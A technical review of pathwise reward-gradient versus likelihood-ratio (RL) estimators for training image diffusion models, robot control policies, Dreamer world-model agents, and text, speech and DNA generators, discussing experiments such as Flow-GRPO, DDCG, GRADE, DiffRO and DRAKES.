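E[ΔR · Δx] ≈ σ² · J · Jᵀ · ∇r̃(x)

Here σ is the size of the perturbation, J is the Jacobian of the remaining sampling steps, and r̃ is the learned score averaged over nearby pictures. Averaging smooths out jumps in the score, so the method also works with rewards that have no derivative. The product J · Jᵀ gives more weight to changes that the sampler can easily produce.

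Applying the same direction at every step relies on the assumption that a change added to a noisy latent causes a similar change in the finished picture. DRTune makes a comparable simplification when it passes a gradient back without the network's Jacobians. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples but argue that the assumption holds well enough in practice.

One experiment compared the new method with the official implementation of Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without a KL penalty or classifier-free guidance. Both methods used 864 pictures per epoch. The rewards were PickScore, a vision-language model's confidence that the picture matches its caption, and a weighted sum of the two. On PickScore, Flow-GRPO reached 23.43 after 1,000 epochs, and the new method reached a slightly higher value much sooner. The gap was wider for the other two rewards. At equal reward,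 the two methods had lost about the same amount of diversity.

Finite-difference flow optimisation reached a chosen level of the combined reward in 19 times fewer GPU hours than Flow-GRPO when both methods trained with 40 denoising steps, and in 5 times fewer with 10 steps. Part of this advantage comes from slow code, because the official Flow-GRPO implementation took 75% longer than its components required with 40 steps and 87% longer with 10. Removing the overhead from both methods reduces the factors to about 11 and 3.

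### What happened when the true gradient replaced the pairs

McAllister and colleagues also changed their method one part at a time, training each version with the combined reward. The table shows how well the pictures matched their prompts on OneIG-Bench, a separate benchmark.

| Version | After 200 epochs | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| + improved random sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
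| + finite-difference updates | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| + same starting noise within a group | 81.11 | 83.95 |
| + more prompts per epoch (full method) | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| Full method, but with the true reward gradient | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| True gradient, also backpropagated through the sampler | 66.69 | 68.78 |

The second-to-last row is the most informative for comparing the two training methods. It replaces ΔR · Δx with the derivative of the reward, which McAllister and colleagues computed by backpropagating through the reward models. As in the full method, the update pushes every denoising step in the same direction, so the test measures the value of knowing the derivative apart from the problem of propagating it through the sampler. Knowing the derivative did not help. The result was 0.66 points lower after 200 epochs and 0.52 points lower at its best, but these differences are too small to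 show that the derivative did harm.

This is surprising because a derivative contains much more information than a pair of rewards. Averaging had probably already removed most of the disadvantage of using pairs. Each epoch used 432 pairs, so the 200-epoch results reflect 172,800 pictures. By then, the precision of a single estimate may no longer limit progress. The true gradient could still have been much faster over the first few thousand pictures, where reward-gradient methods make most of their gains, but the two columns would not show it.

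The benchmark also differed from the reward, so the true gradient may have raised the reward faster without making pictures match their prompts any better. McAllister and colleagues suggest that raw derivatives can point towards flaws in the reward, whereas Δx is a difference between two pictures the generator made. Their test does not separate this explanation from the averaging one.

The last row shows a much larger effect. Sending the true gradient back through all the sampling steps gave worse results than Flow-GRPO. Clark and colleagues also found long backward chains harmful, but the drop here is more severe. Neither of the last two rows tests a short chain such as DRaFT-1 or LeapAlign, so this result can't be generalized to all reward-gradient training.

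McAllister and colleagues included ReFL in a separate comparison on PickScore. Their method reached the highest value, 23.76, after generating 400,000 pictures. They estimated the number of pictures for ReFL and DDPO from training steps, so they describe this part of the comparison as approximate.

### How much of the early gap remains

The table of changes also shows how much a weak implementation can limit RL. Replacing only Flow-GRPO's random sampler produced roughly half of the full method's improvement after 200 epochs and 72% of its improvement in the best result. The new sampler gives the network more consistent noise levels and keeps the added noise in proportion to the noise already present, but it provides no new information about the reward.

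Other work has also reduced the computing that RL needs. *BranchGRPO*, which lets several images share their early denoising steps, reports 698 seconds per iteration for DanceGRPO, 289 for MixGRPO and 148 for its own fastest version, with a slight loss of quality. Nahim and colleagues list TempFlow-GRPO at 97% on GenEval after 3,800 steps, compared with 95% after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO.

None of these studies repeated the test with 45 animals, so none directly updates the original factor of 200. The GPU hours that Shen and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate. If the fastest version of BranchGRPO kept its 4.7-fold advantage over DanceGRPO in their set-up, the gap of 20 to 30 times would shrink to between four and six. If the saving were instead seven- to eightfold, as it was for Advantage Weighted Matching over Flow-GRPO on FLUX, the gap would be two to four times. These figures assume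 that speed-ups carry over from one set-up to another. They also leave out recent improvements to reward-gradient methods, which would widen the gap again.

The gradient's remaining advantage may be larger when measured in generated samples. LeapAlign's full run used 19,200 pictures. Finite-difference flow optimisation generates about that many in 22 epochs, and it runs for up to 1,000. However, the two studies used different models and rewards, and RL does not always need so many pictures. In another experiment by McAllister and colleagues, one of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of pictures by hand in about four hours, and training on these choices alone visibly changed the model's output.

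## When does the gradient itself mislead?

The pathwise estimator is unbiased only if the score is continuous. For example, suppose x = θ + ε, where ε is unit Gaussian noise, and the score is 1 when x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the probability that x is positive. At θ = 0, its derivative with respect to θ is 0.399, the height of the normal curve at its centre. But the score is flat on both sides of the step, so every pathwise gradient sample is zero. Even a million samples would average zero, and their variance would also be zero, so the trainer couldn't use it to detect the error.

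The true gradient comes from samples that cross the step. If θ rises by 0.01, about 0.4% of samples move from below 0 to above it, and each gains a full point. The slope at a single sample can't capture this jump. The likelihood-ratio estimator compares samples on the two sides of the step. With a baseline of ½, a positive draw contributes ½ · ε and a negative draw contributes −½ · ε, so every sample contributes |ε|/2. The average is 0.399, which equals the true gradient, and 100 samples estimate it to within about 0.03.

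### Steep scores

A learned score is usually continuous, but it can still climb steeply. Suppose the step becomes a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001. The pathwise estimator is now unbiased. About 0.04% of samples land on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000, so the average is again 0.399. With a batch of 100, however, there is a 96% chance that no sample lands there, in which case the estimate and its measured variance are both zero. If one sample lands on the ramp, the estimate is 10, which is 25 times too large.

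Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, call this "empirical bias". An estimator has it if its samples nearly always cluster tightly around a wrong value. They prove that such an estimator must have a large true variance, though a finite batch rarely reveals it. For the ramp, this variance is about 399 per sample, compared with 0.09 for the likelihood-ratio estimator with its baseline.

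Clipping each sample's slope can make the estimate worse. With a limit of 1, the rare slope of 1,000 would count as 1, and the average would fall from 0.399 to 0.0004. A larger batch would not remove this bias.

Something similar could happen with an image score, such as a vision-language model's probability that a picture contains four horses. If that probability is close to zero for a picture of three horses, it is nearly flat around that picture, and its gradient is unlikely to show how to add a fourth horse. RL can still learn from the score if the generator sometimes draws four. How often real learned scores behave like this has to be measured, and most of the direct evidence on steep scores comes from robotics.

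### Stiff contact in simulated control

In robot control, the model being trained is a policy that chooses actions such as forces, and a physics simulator computes how well they worked. If the simulator is differentiable, a trainer can backpropagate the result through it to the policy. Suh and colleagues compared the resulting gradient with the likelihood-ratio estimator on small tasks in which objects touch, collide or slide. Contact is hard to differentiate because forces change abruptly when two bodies meet. Many simulators model contact as a stiff spring, which makes the force change continuously but steeply.

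In one task, a block pushes another towards a target over 200 time steps. The pathwise estimator learned faster with a soft spring (stiffness 10), but the likelihood-ratio estimator learned faster with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000). This fits the paper's variance bound for the likelihood-ratio estimator, which grows with the number of steps and dimensions but does not depend on how steep the simulator is.

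Other tasks have discontinuities. In one, a ball hits a pivoting bar and the aim is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the gradient improves the shot until the ball misses the bar. The pathwise estimator went past this point and could not recover, since the gradient there contains no information about the bar. The likelihood-ratio estimator stopped before reaching it, because some of its noisy shots had already missed and lowered the average momentum transfer. In a tennis-like game with a 21-parameter policy, pathwise training still missed many balls after the likelihood-ratio method had learned to return them.

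The estimators therefore ended at different solutions, whereas ordinary variance should only slow one of them down. Suh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why RL has solved physical tasks that gradient-based methods struggled with. They deliberately used simple tasks to illustrate failures, so their results do not show how common such failures are.

### Mixing the two gradients

Both estimators have regions where they work well, which makes it natural to combine them:

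estimate = α · g₁ + (1 − α) · g₀

Here g₁ is the pathwise estimate, g₀ is the likelihood-ratio estimate, and α lies between 0 and 1. An older rule, inverse-variance weighting, sets α = v₀/(v₀ + v₁), where v₀ and v₁ are the measured variances of the two estimates. This minimises the variance of the mixture if the measurements are accurate and the estimates are independent. For the step score, though, v₁ is zero, so the rule sets α = 1 and gives all the weight to the pathwise estimate, which is wrong.

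The α-order estimator of Suh and colleagues adds a safeguard. Let e be a bound on the error of g₀ that holds with high probability, and let γ be the largest error the trainer will accept. The method minimises the measured variance subject to

e + α · |g₁ − g₀| ≤ γ

Suppose g₁ = 0 and g₀ = 0.40 for the step score, with e = 0.1 and γ = 0.2. The largest permitted α is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the mixture is 0.30, within 0.1 of the true gradient. If e is larger than γ, there are too few samples to guarantee the requested accuracy, and the method uses g₀ alone.

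In the tests by Suh and colleagues, the mixture gave more weight to g₀ near discontinuities and to g₁ elsewhere. It avoided the failures of pathwise training and learned slightly faster than the likelihood-ratio estimator on the friction and tennis tasks.

### The 2026 re-examination

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with the original code and then ran tests on standard robotics benchmarks. In 2018, Parmas had proposed mixing the gradients with inverse-variance weighting, so the reply also re-examines a criticism of his own method.

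The repeated experiments confirmed the problem on the friction and tennis tasks, where pathwise training and inverse-variance weighting stalled while the α-order estimator kept improving. The exception was the stiff pushing task, where the α-order estimator chose nearly the same weights as inverse-variance weighting. The stiff spring was therefore causing ordinary variance that was visible in the samples.

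But the α-order estimator was hard to use. Its threshold γ needed a separate value for each task, ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, the bound e often became so wide that α fell to zero, and the method discarded pathwise gradients even where they were accurate.

Onoda and colleagues propose a different safeguard, DDCG (discontinuity detection composite gradient). It checks whether the slopes vary enough to account for the variation in the scores:

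v₁ + margin ≥ 2(1 − c) · Var[r]/σ² − 2|g₁|²

In this test, v₁ is the measured variance of individual pathwise samples, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the margin allows for error in v₁. The constant c allows the score to depart from a quadratic shape. If the inequality holds, DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting. Otherwise, it uses the likelihood-ratio estimate alone.

For the step score, the ratings have a variance of 0.25 but all the slopes are zero. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.35 and v₁ is 0, so the test detects the hidden step, provided the margin is small. A linear score passes because its constant slope fully explains the variation in the ratings. DDCG matched or beat the α-order estimator on the original tasks with c fixed at 0.3, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results.

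On the CartPole, Ant and Hopper benchmarks, however, the α-order estimator did no better than inverse-variance weighting, even after tuning. Onoda and colleagues had made contact 10 times stiffer than usual for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper, which should have favoured a method that looks for discontinuities. IVW-H, which doesn't test for discontinuities, did best on those two tasks. It computes a separate inverse-variance weight for every time step and action dimension.

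They therefore recommend controlling variance step by step on tasks like these and using explicit detection only for problems with known discontinuities. Three benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general rule, but neither estimator did well alone on Ant, so the results support mixing the gradients more strongly than using either one.

### Chaotic dynamics

A score can also become steep because it depends on many mild steps whose derivatives multiply. Consider the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which keeps any number between 0 and 1 in that range. It is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting value grow until the outcomes are unrelated. A tiny difference doubles at each step on average, so after 50 steps the derivative of the result with respect to the starting value is typically around 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵.

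If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the starting value, the average result is close to 0.5 almost wherever the sequence starts, so the average's true gradient is nearly zero. Pathwise samples are still around 10¹⁵ in size, with either sign. A likelihood-ratio sample with a baseline of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 35, because the result always stays between 0 and 1.

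*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in robot simulation, molecular dynamics and the training of learned optimisers. The cause is a product of Jacobians like the one that inflates gradients in long denoising chains. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, averaging over random actions made the objective look smooth, but the variance of its pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of time steps.

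They then tried to teach Ant to walk by backpropagating through 400 steps. The exact gradient failed to produce any useful policy despite an extensive search over training settings, and no clipping limit they tried helped. Inserting a stop-gradient at regular intervals worked, but only within a narrow range of intervals. With shorter intervals, the robot lunged a small distance and stayed on its feet, and with longer ones, training failed completely. PPO easily outperformed all these versions.

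Chaos depends on the state of the system as well as its equations. When Metz and colleagues shrank Ant's initial policy weights to a hundredth of their size, the gradients stopped exploding. They recommend checking whether the Jacobians amplify small changes and, if they do, trying estimators that need only the score.

It is also possible to keep the gradient and shorten the chain. Short-horizon methods backpropagate through a few dozen steps and use a critic to predict the reward that follows. Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, adjust the number of steps during training to avoid stiff contacts. Their error bound explains why this should help:

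error ≤ H · B_r · B_π · (½ + B_f^(H−1))

H is the number of steps, and B_r, B_π and B_f are the steepest slopes of the reward, the policy and the simulator. If B_f is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with H. Their method got 40% more reward than RL baselines across a set of locomotion tasks, so PPO's better result in the experiment by Metz and colleagues does not extend to every way of using simulator gradients.

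### The Dreamer agents

Metz and colleagues mention another remedy, replacing the simulator with a learned approximation that may be better behaved. But *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) finds that gradients through neural simulators of chaotic systems also explode over long horizons. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, are one example of how researchers handled the choice.

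Each Dreamer agent has a world model, a network that learns to predict future states and rewards from past experience and proposed actions. The policy trains on sequences that the world model predicts. Because the world model is a neural network, a trainer can either backpropagate the gradient of the predicted reward through it to the policy or use only the reward's value.

| Version | Continuous actions | Discrete actions |
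|---|---|---|
| DreamerV1 (2019) | Backpropagation | Backpropagation with straight-through gradients |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Backpropagation | REINFORCE |
| DreamerV3, first version (2023) | Backpropagation | REINFORCE |
| DreamerV3, *Nature* version (2025) | REINFORCE | REINFORCE |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Not used by the policy | PMPO, a policy-gradient method |

DreamerV1, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dream to Control*, backpropagated through 15 predicted steps. A value network estimated the rewards beyond those steps, which kept the chain of derivatives short. Hafner and colleagues argued that this approach used the world model's derivatives efficiently. On 20 continuous control tasks, the agent averaged 823 points after 5 million steps in the environment. D4PG, a strong agent without a world model, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. The comparison shows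 the value of the whole design but doesn't isolate the contribution of backpropagation.

For discrete actions, DreamerV1 used the straight-through estimator, which makes a discrete choice in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The resulting gradient has low variance but is biased.

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly with DreamerV2, in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, by combining the backpropagation and REINFORCE estimators in one loss with an adjustable weight. They reasoned that backpropagation might learn faster at first because its variance is low, while REINFORCE might reach a better solution because it is unbiased. REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari games, where actions are discrete, and backpropagation worked substantially better for continuous control. The final agent used only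 the better estimator in each case.

Hafner and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the agent, which mixed straight-through gradients with REINFORCE, on 55 Atari games. With straight-through gradients alone, the agent did worse on 44 games and better on 5. With REINFORCE alone, it did worse on 24 and better on 18. They suspect that the bias of straight-through gradients caused the large drop in the first case. A mixture could still help on some games, notably James Bond and Seaquest.

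The first version of DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), kept this division. The revised paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, switched to REINFORCE for continuous actions too, so one estimator served every task. It reports the best results to date on benchmarks of 18 continuous control tasks with sensor inputs and 20 with images. Good continuous control therefore did not require a gradient through the world model, although these results do not show which estimator would do better in the same agent.

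*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the latest version, which freezes the large transformer that serves as the world model and trains only small policy and value networks on the transformer's predictions. The policy chooses among discrete actions. Its training method, PMPO, uses the sign of each advantage and ignores its size. From recorded play alone, the agent learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

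Hafner and colleagues chose PMPO because it needs no reward rescaling and weights tasks equally even when their rewards differ in size. They do not cite chaos or steep predictions as reasons. Backpropagation would have been awkward in any case, because the actions are discrete and the world model needs four passes through the transformer to generate each frame.

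## Can reward gradients train models that produce text or other discrete tokens?

Yes, but training has to replace the derivative of the drawn token with the derivative of something smoother, which usually biases the gradient. DreamerV1 did this for discrete actions, and its successors switched to REINFORCE. Recent experiments with text, speech and biological sequences have had more success.

### Where the chain breaks

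A text generator first computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. From the hidden state it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. These steps are all differentiable. The sampler then draws a token according to the probabilities.

We can write the drawn token as a one-hot vector y, with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. The learned score uses y to rate the text, and the generator uses it to predict the next token. Each network multiplies y by a matrix E, which has one row per token, to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. This multiplication is also differentiable, so the only factor in the chain rule that blocks the gradient is the derivative of y with respect to the logits, which is zero wherever it exists.

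Sampling a discrete token is not differentiable, and a text of 64 tokens requires 64 such steps. Each step blocks the gradient from the learned score to the logits, and also the gradient through that token's effect on the choice of later ones.

### Gumbel-softmax on a three-word vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary is "horse", "dog" and "cat", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One way to draw a word is to add a separate random number to the logarithm of each probability and pick the word with the largest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this picks each word with exactly its probability. A Gumbel number is −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The randomness now comes from outside the network, as with the Gaussian noise in a diffusion sampler, and picking the largest total is the only step without a useful derivative.

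Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax:

y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Here g_i is the Gumbel number for word i, and τ is the temperature. The table follows one draw.

| | horse | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Gumbel number | −0.19 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Total | −0.88 | −0.53 | −1.24 |
| Output at τ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
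| Output at τ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

An ordinary sampler would draw "dog", which has the largest total. At τ = 0.1, Gumbel-softmax gives nearly the same result. At τ = 2, the next network receives a blend of 0.33 times the embedding of "horse", 0.39 times that of "dog" and 0.28 times that of "cat", which is not the embedding of any word.

The bias comes from these blends. A learned score trains on real text, so nothing controls its values in between. Suppose it happens to be

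r(y) = 4 · y_horse · y_dog

This is zero for all three real words, so the true gradient is zero. But the blend at τ = 2 scores 0.52, and its gradient would train the generator to mix "horse" and "dog". At τ = 0.1, the output scores only 0.12, and the bias vanishes as the temperature approaches zero.

Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance. The derivative of y_horse with respect to its own logit is y_horse · (1 − y_horse)/τ, which can be as large as 1/(4τ). As τ falls, the output changes more steeply between one word and another. Most draws then land where the slope is almost zero, and a few land where it is very large, as with the steep scores described earlier.

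### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax uses the real word in the forward pass and the blend's derivative in the backward pass:

y_ST = y_hard + y − sg(y)

Here y_hard is the one-hot vector for the word with the largest total, and sg is the stop-gradient. As in LeapAlign's latent connectors, the last two terms cancel in value, but only y contributes a derivative. Both the learned score and the generator now receive real text, so the score no longer has to rate blends.

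The gradient is still biased. In the example, the sampler draws "dog" and the learned score correctly returns zero. But the slope of r at "dog" is 4 in the direction of "horse", which implies that a complete swap would raise the score by 4, when the true change is zero. At τ = 2, this draw gives a gradient of 0.44 for the logit of "horse" and −0.18 for the logit of "cat". Such errors don't average out, because every draw of "horse" or "dog" lowers the logit of "cat" and draws of "cat" have no effect.

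Lowering the temperature removes the bias in this example but not in general. For a single token at a very low temperature, the estimator compares two words using the average of the slopes of the score r at those words. This average equals the difference between their scores if r is quadratic, but may differ greatly from it otherwise. REINFORCE avoids the problem by sampling both words and using their actual scores.

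Early GANs for text used both ways of handling the break in the gradient. SeqGAN (Yu et al., 2016) used the discriminator's output as a reward for REINFORCE. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016) instead used Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate through the discriminator.

### GRADE: reward gradients for a language model

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) tested Gumbel-softmax and its straight-through version on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model had to continue the beginning of a film review in a positive tone, using at most 64 new tokens. The learned score was a classifier built on the same Qwen model. Nel trained the classifier's final layers on 5,000 labelled reviews, and it classified more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly. Each method updated low-rank adapters 250 times with 16 texts per update, or 4,000 texts in total.

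| Method | Test reward | Gradient variation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| Straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given | 1.5 hours |

The straight-through version reached the highest reward by a clear margin. It took twice as long as REINFORCE because each update backpropagates through both the generator and the learned score. Nel describes the third column as a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another, but on either reading, the straight-through gradients varied much less than those of REINFORCE.

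That doesn't show that they were more accurate, because a biased estimate can be consistent and still point in the wrong direction, as in the three-word example. The best evidence that the direction was useful is the test reward, but this comes from the same classifier that the generator was trained against. No second classifier or human rated the texts, so they may have become more positive or only better at getting high scores from that classifier.

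The KL figures add to this doubt. The straight-through model reached a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from the original model, while the REINFORCE model stayed near zero. All methods were supposed to maximise the reward minus 0.1 times the KL. If the reported KL is the one in that objective, REINFORCE did better on it, scoring about 0.6 against about −0.3 for the straight-through model, even though its reward was lower.

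REINFORCE also had little chance to learn. Its model barely moved from its starting point, and 4,000 short texts are few for an RL method. All methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The RL baselines did not include GRPO or any other method that compares several outputs for the same prompt.

The result for plain Gumbel-softmax contradicts the paper's theory. Nel states a proposition that Gumbel-softmax gradients never vary more than policy gradients, given "mild regularity conditions" on the reward. In the experiment, they varied more than 1,000 times as much as REINFORCE gradients. The proof sketch assumes that pathwise gradients are less noisy when the score is smooth. But sin(10x) is mathematically smooth and still gives noisier pathwise gradients, so the conditions would have to limit how steep the score can be. They would also have to cover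 the generator, since the gradient passes through a long chain of the generator's predictions.

Nel reports that the plain version's gradients sometimes exploded, with norms above 200. The straight-through version backpropagates through the same number of tokens, so length alone can't be the cause. The blends probably caused the explosions. The temperature was supposed to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but training stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.82, so the generator's inputs and outputs were heavy blends throughout. The plain version's reward stayed near 0.35 during training but was 0.590 in the final test, which used real tokens. This suggests that the classifier scored blends quite differently from real text.

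### Why the learned score must share the generator's vocabulary

The learned score in GRADE had to use the same vocabulary as the generator. For the blend at τ = 2, it computes 0.33 · e(horse) + 0.39 · e(dog) + 0.28 · e(cat), where e is a token's embedding in the learned score's own matrix. That matrix must have a row for each of the generator's tokens, but its embeddings can differ from the generator's.

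Suppose the learned score instead splits "horse" into the tokens "hor" and "se" but keeps "dog" whole. A blend of "horse" and "dog" would then have to combine two tokens with one, and there is no obvious way to do that. Normally, software would convert the generator's tokens to text and split the text again, but neither operation has a useful derivative. The straight-through estimator doesn't solve this because, although its forward pass produces real text that any program can rate, its backward pass still needs a derivative with respect to the generator's tokens.

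This requirement rules out most existing scores for a given language model, including those from another company's model, a program or a person. A developer can train a new score on the generator's vocabulary, as Nel did. Scalar-reward RL avoids this restriction because it needs only a number for the finished text.

The requirement to share a vocabulary is easier to meet outside text. DNA has a four-letter alphabet and proteins have 20 standard amino acids, so separate networks can easily use the same symbols. Speech generators have their own vocabularies of sound tokens, and training a score on these tokens can take less compute than training it on audio.

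### Speech synthesis with DiffRO

Many speech generators work in two stages. First, a language model turns text into speech tokens (25 per second of audio in Alibaba's CosyVoice 3). Then a flow-matching model and a vocoder, a network that produces the sound wave, turn the tokens into audio. Rating the audio takes a lot of compute because the flow-matching model and the vocoder must both run for every sample.

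Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, rate the speech tokens directly. Their method, DiffRO, trains a speech recogniser to read tokens instead of audio. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the recogniser gives to the text the system was supposed to say:

r = log P(correct text | speech tokens)

Gumbel-softmax carries the gradient of this reward back to the language model. On CosyVoice 2, DiffRO reduced the word error rate from 1.56% to 0.78% on a standard Chinese test and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. These rates come from separate recognisers run on the finished audio, so the gains don't depend on the score used in training. On a version of CosyVoice 2 fine-tuned for five speakers, DiffRO had error rates of 1.09% in Chinese and 2.57% in English, compared with 1.27% and 3.28% for DPO, which trains directly on pairs of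 better and worse outputs.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CosyVoice 3*, adopted DiffRO for a newer system with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also penalise the KL divergence between the old and new models. Instead of estimating it from the tokens drawn, they sum over every token in the vocabulary at each step:

KL = Σ_t Σ_k p_θ(k | t) · log[p_θ(k | t) / p_pre(k | t)]

where t is the position and k the token. For the sequence so far, this gives the exact divergence at each step and has an ordinary derivative with respect to the probabilities.

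When the reward model rates tokens instead of audio, training can change its score much more than the sound. In one test, Gao and colleagues trained the language model towards a low sound quality of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The token-based score fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate network's rating of the audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The flow-matching model and the vocoder had been trained on clean recordings and removed most of the noise encoded in the tokens. Pronunciation depends more directly on the tokens, which may explain why the word error rate improved so much.

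### DiffRO against GRPO

A second Alibaba study, *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained CosyVoice 2 with DiffRO, GRPO or both. Under GRPO, the model generated eight outputs for each text, and recognition accuracy served as the reward. Speaker similarity measures how closely the voice matches the sample it should imitate.

| Method | Chinese word error (%) | English word error (%) | Chinese speaker similarity | English speaker similarity |
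|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.28 | 6.07 | 77.64 | 70.87 |
| DiffRO | 3.42 | 5.69 | 77.00 | 70.01 |
| GRPO | 3.71 | 5.97 | 77.26 | 70.26 |
| Both, all samples | 3.78 | 6.24 | 77.04 | 70.13 |
| Both, with sample filter | 3.38 | 5.40 | 76.73 | 69.97 |
| Both, with filter and duration reward | 3.33 | 5.28 | 77.37 | 70.41 |

DiffRO reduced errors by 20% in Chinese and 6% in English, compared with 13% and 2% for GRPO, but it lost slightly more speaker similarity than GRPO did. GRPO's gain in English is so small that it could be due to chance, and the study doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

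The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the gradient, because the two methods used different rewards. DiffRO used the recogniser's log-probability, which changes when a correct word becomes slightly clearer. GRPO used the recogniser's accuracy, which changes only when it gets a different number of words right. Some of DiffRO's lead may come from its finer reward. A GRPO run with the log-probability as its reward would separate the two effects.

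Adding the two losses together raised English errors above those of the original model. Gao and colleagues found that some sampled outputs repeated tokens and never stopped, and that DiffRO gradients on these outputs were harmful. Their sample filter applies the DiffRO loss only to outputs with a positive advantage, while GRPO still uses the whole group, making good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely. With the filter, error rates fell below those of either method alone.

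During training, speech generators tend to produce slower speech, because it is easier to recognise. The duration reward counters this by penalising outputs whose length differs from the group's median. Length is a count of tokens and has no useful derivative, so the reward is applied through GRPO. Adding this reward improved both error rates and speaker similarity.

DiffRO was also more stable than GRPO. All methods beat the original model during the first 1,000 training steps, but GRPO and the unfiltered combination deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500, while DiffRO and the filtered combination remained stable. This is the opposite of the usual concern, that reward gradients exploit a learned score sooner than reinforcement learning does, but it comes from one system and one set of training settings.

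Later work on emotional speech shows that DiffRO-style training can make words harder to understand when it rewards only emotion. In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained CosyVoice 2 with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.8 in three stages. Their learned score rates content and emotion separately. When they trained with both ratings, outside models measured a word error rate of 4.02% on the final audio. Without the content rating, the rate rose to 13.61%. They could not obtain the original DiffRO implementation, so they tested an imitation with a content reward and a single overall emotion reward. It had a word error rate of 4.35%.

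### DNA and proteins

Masked diffusion models can also generate DNA and protein sequences, but they must sample a symbol for each position they fill in. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) replace this sampling with Gumbel-softmax so that their method, DRAKES, can backpropagate the learned score through the denoising steps, as DRaFT does for images. Like DRaFT-K, DRAKES works better in practice when the gradient passes through only some of the steps. It also includes a KL penalty, and with a perfect optimiser it would produce the original distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).

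They first used the method to design 200-letter stretches of regulatory DNA that make genes more active in a type of human liver cell. They trained the generator and the learned scores on measurements of about 700,000 sequences. To detect whether the generator was exploiting the score, they fine-tuned it with one score and evaluated it with another, trained on sequences from different chromosomes. A third network, trained on other data, predicted whether the DNA would be accessible to the cell's machinery, as active sequences should be.

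The main alternative is SEPO, a policy-gradient method from Zekri and Boullé's *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025). Their network estimates how probable each one-symbol change to a sequence is, relative to the sequence itself. SEPO uses these values to estimate a likelihood ratio and limits updates with clipping like PPO's. The estimate requires sampling additional neighbouring sequences, which takes more computation, but the learned score doesn't have to be differentiable. Zekri and Boullé tested SEPO on the DNA task with the generator that DRAKES had used.

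| Method | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Match to natural sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| SEPO | 7.55 | 99.5% | 0.50 |
| SEPO with additional sampling steps | 7.64 | 99.9% | 0.64 |

The last column shows the correlation between the frequencies of three-letter strings in the generated sequences and in the most active natural ones. SEPO reached higher activity than DRAKES, but its sequences resembled natural ones less. Zekri and Boullé argue that activity and accessibility matter more than this resemblance. But both are network predictions, which are least reliable for unnatural sequences, so only laboratory tests could decide which designs are better.

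Without its KL penalty, DRAKES did worse than SEPO on all three measures. The penalty is optional in SEPO, so this comparison, which favours RL, may be the fairer one. The evaluation score was also a weak safeguard, because it rose without the penalty even though accessibility and the match to natural sequences fell. Wang and colleagues explain that different chromosomes contain many similar stretches of DNA, so the training and evaluation scores were not really independent.

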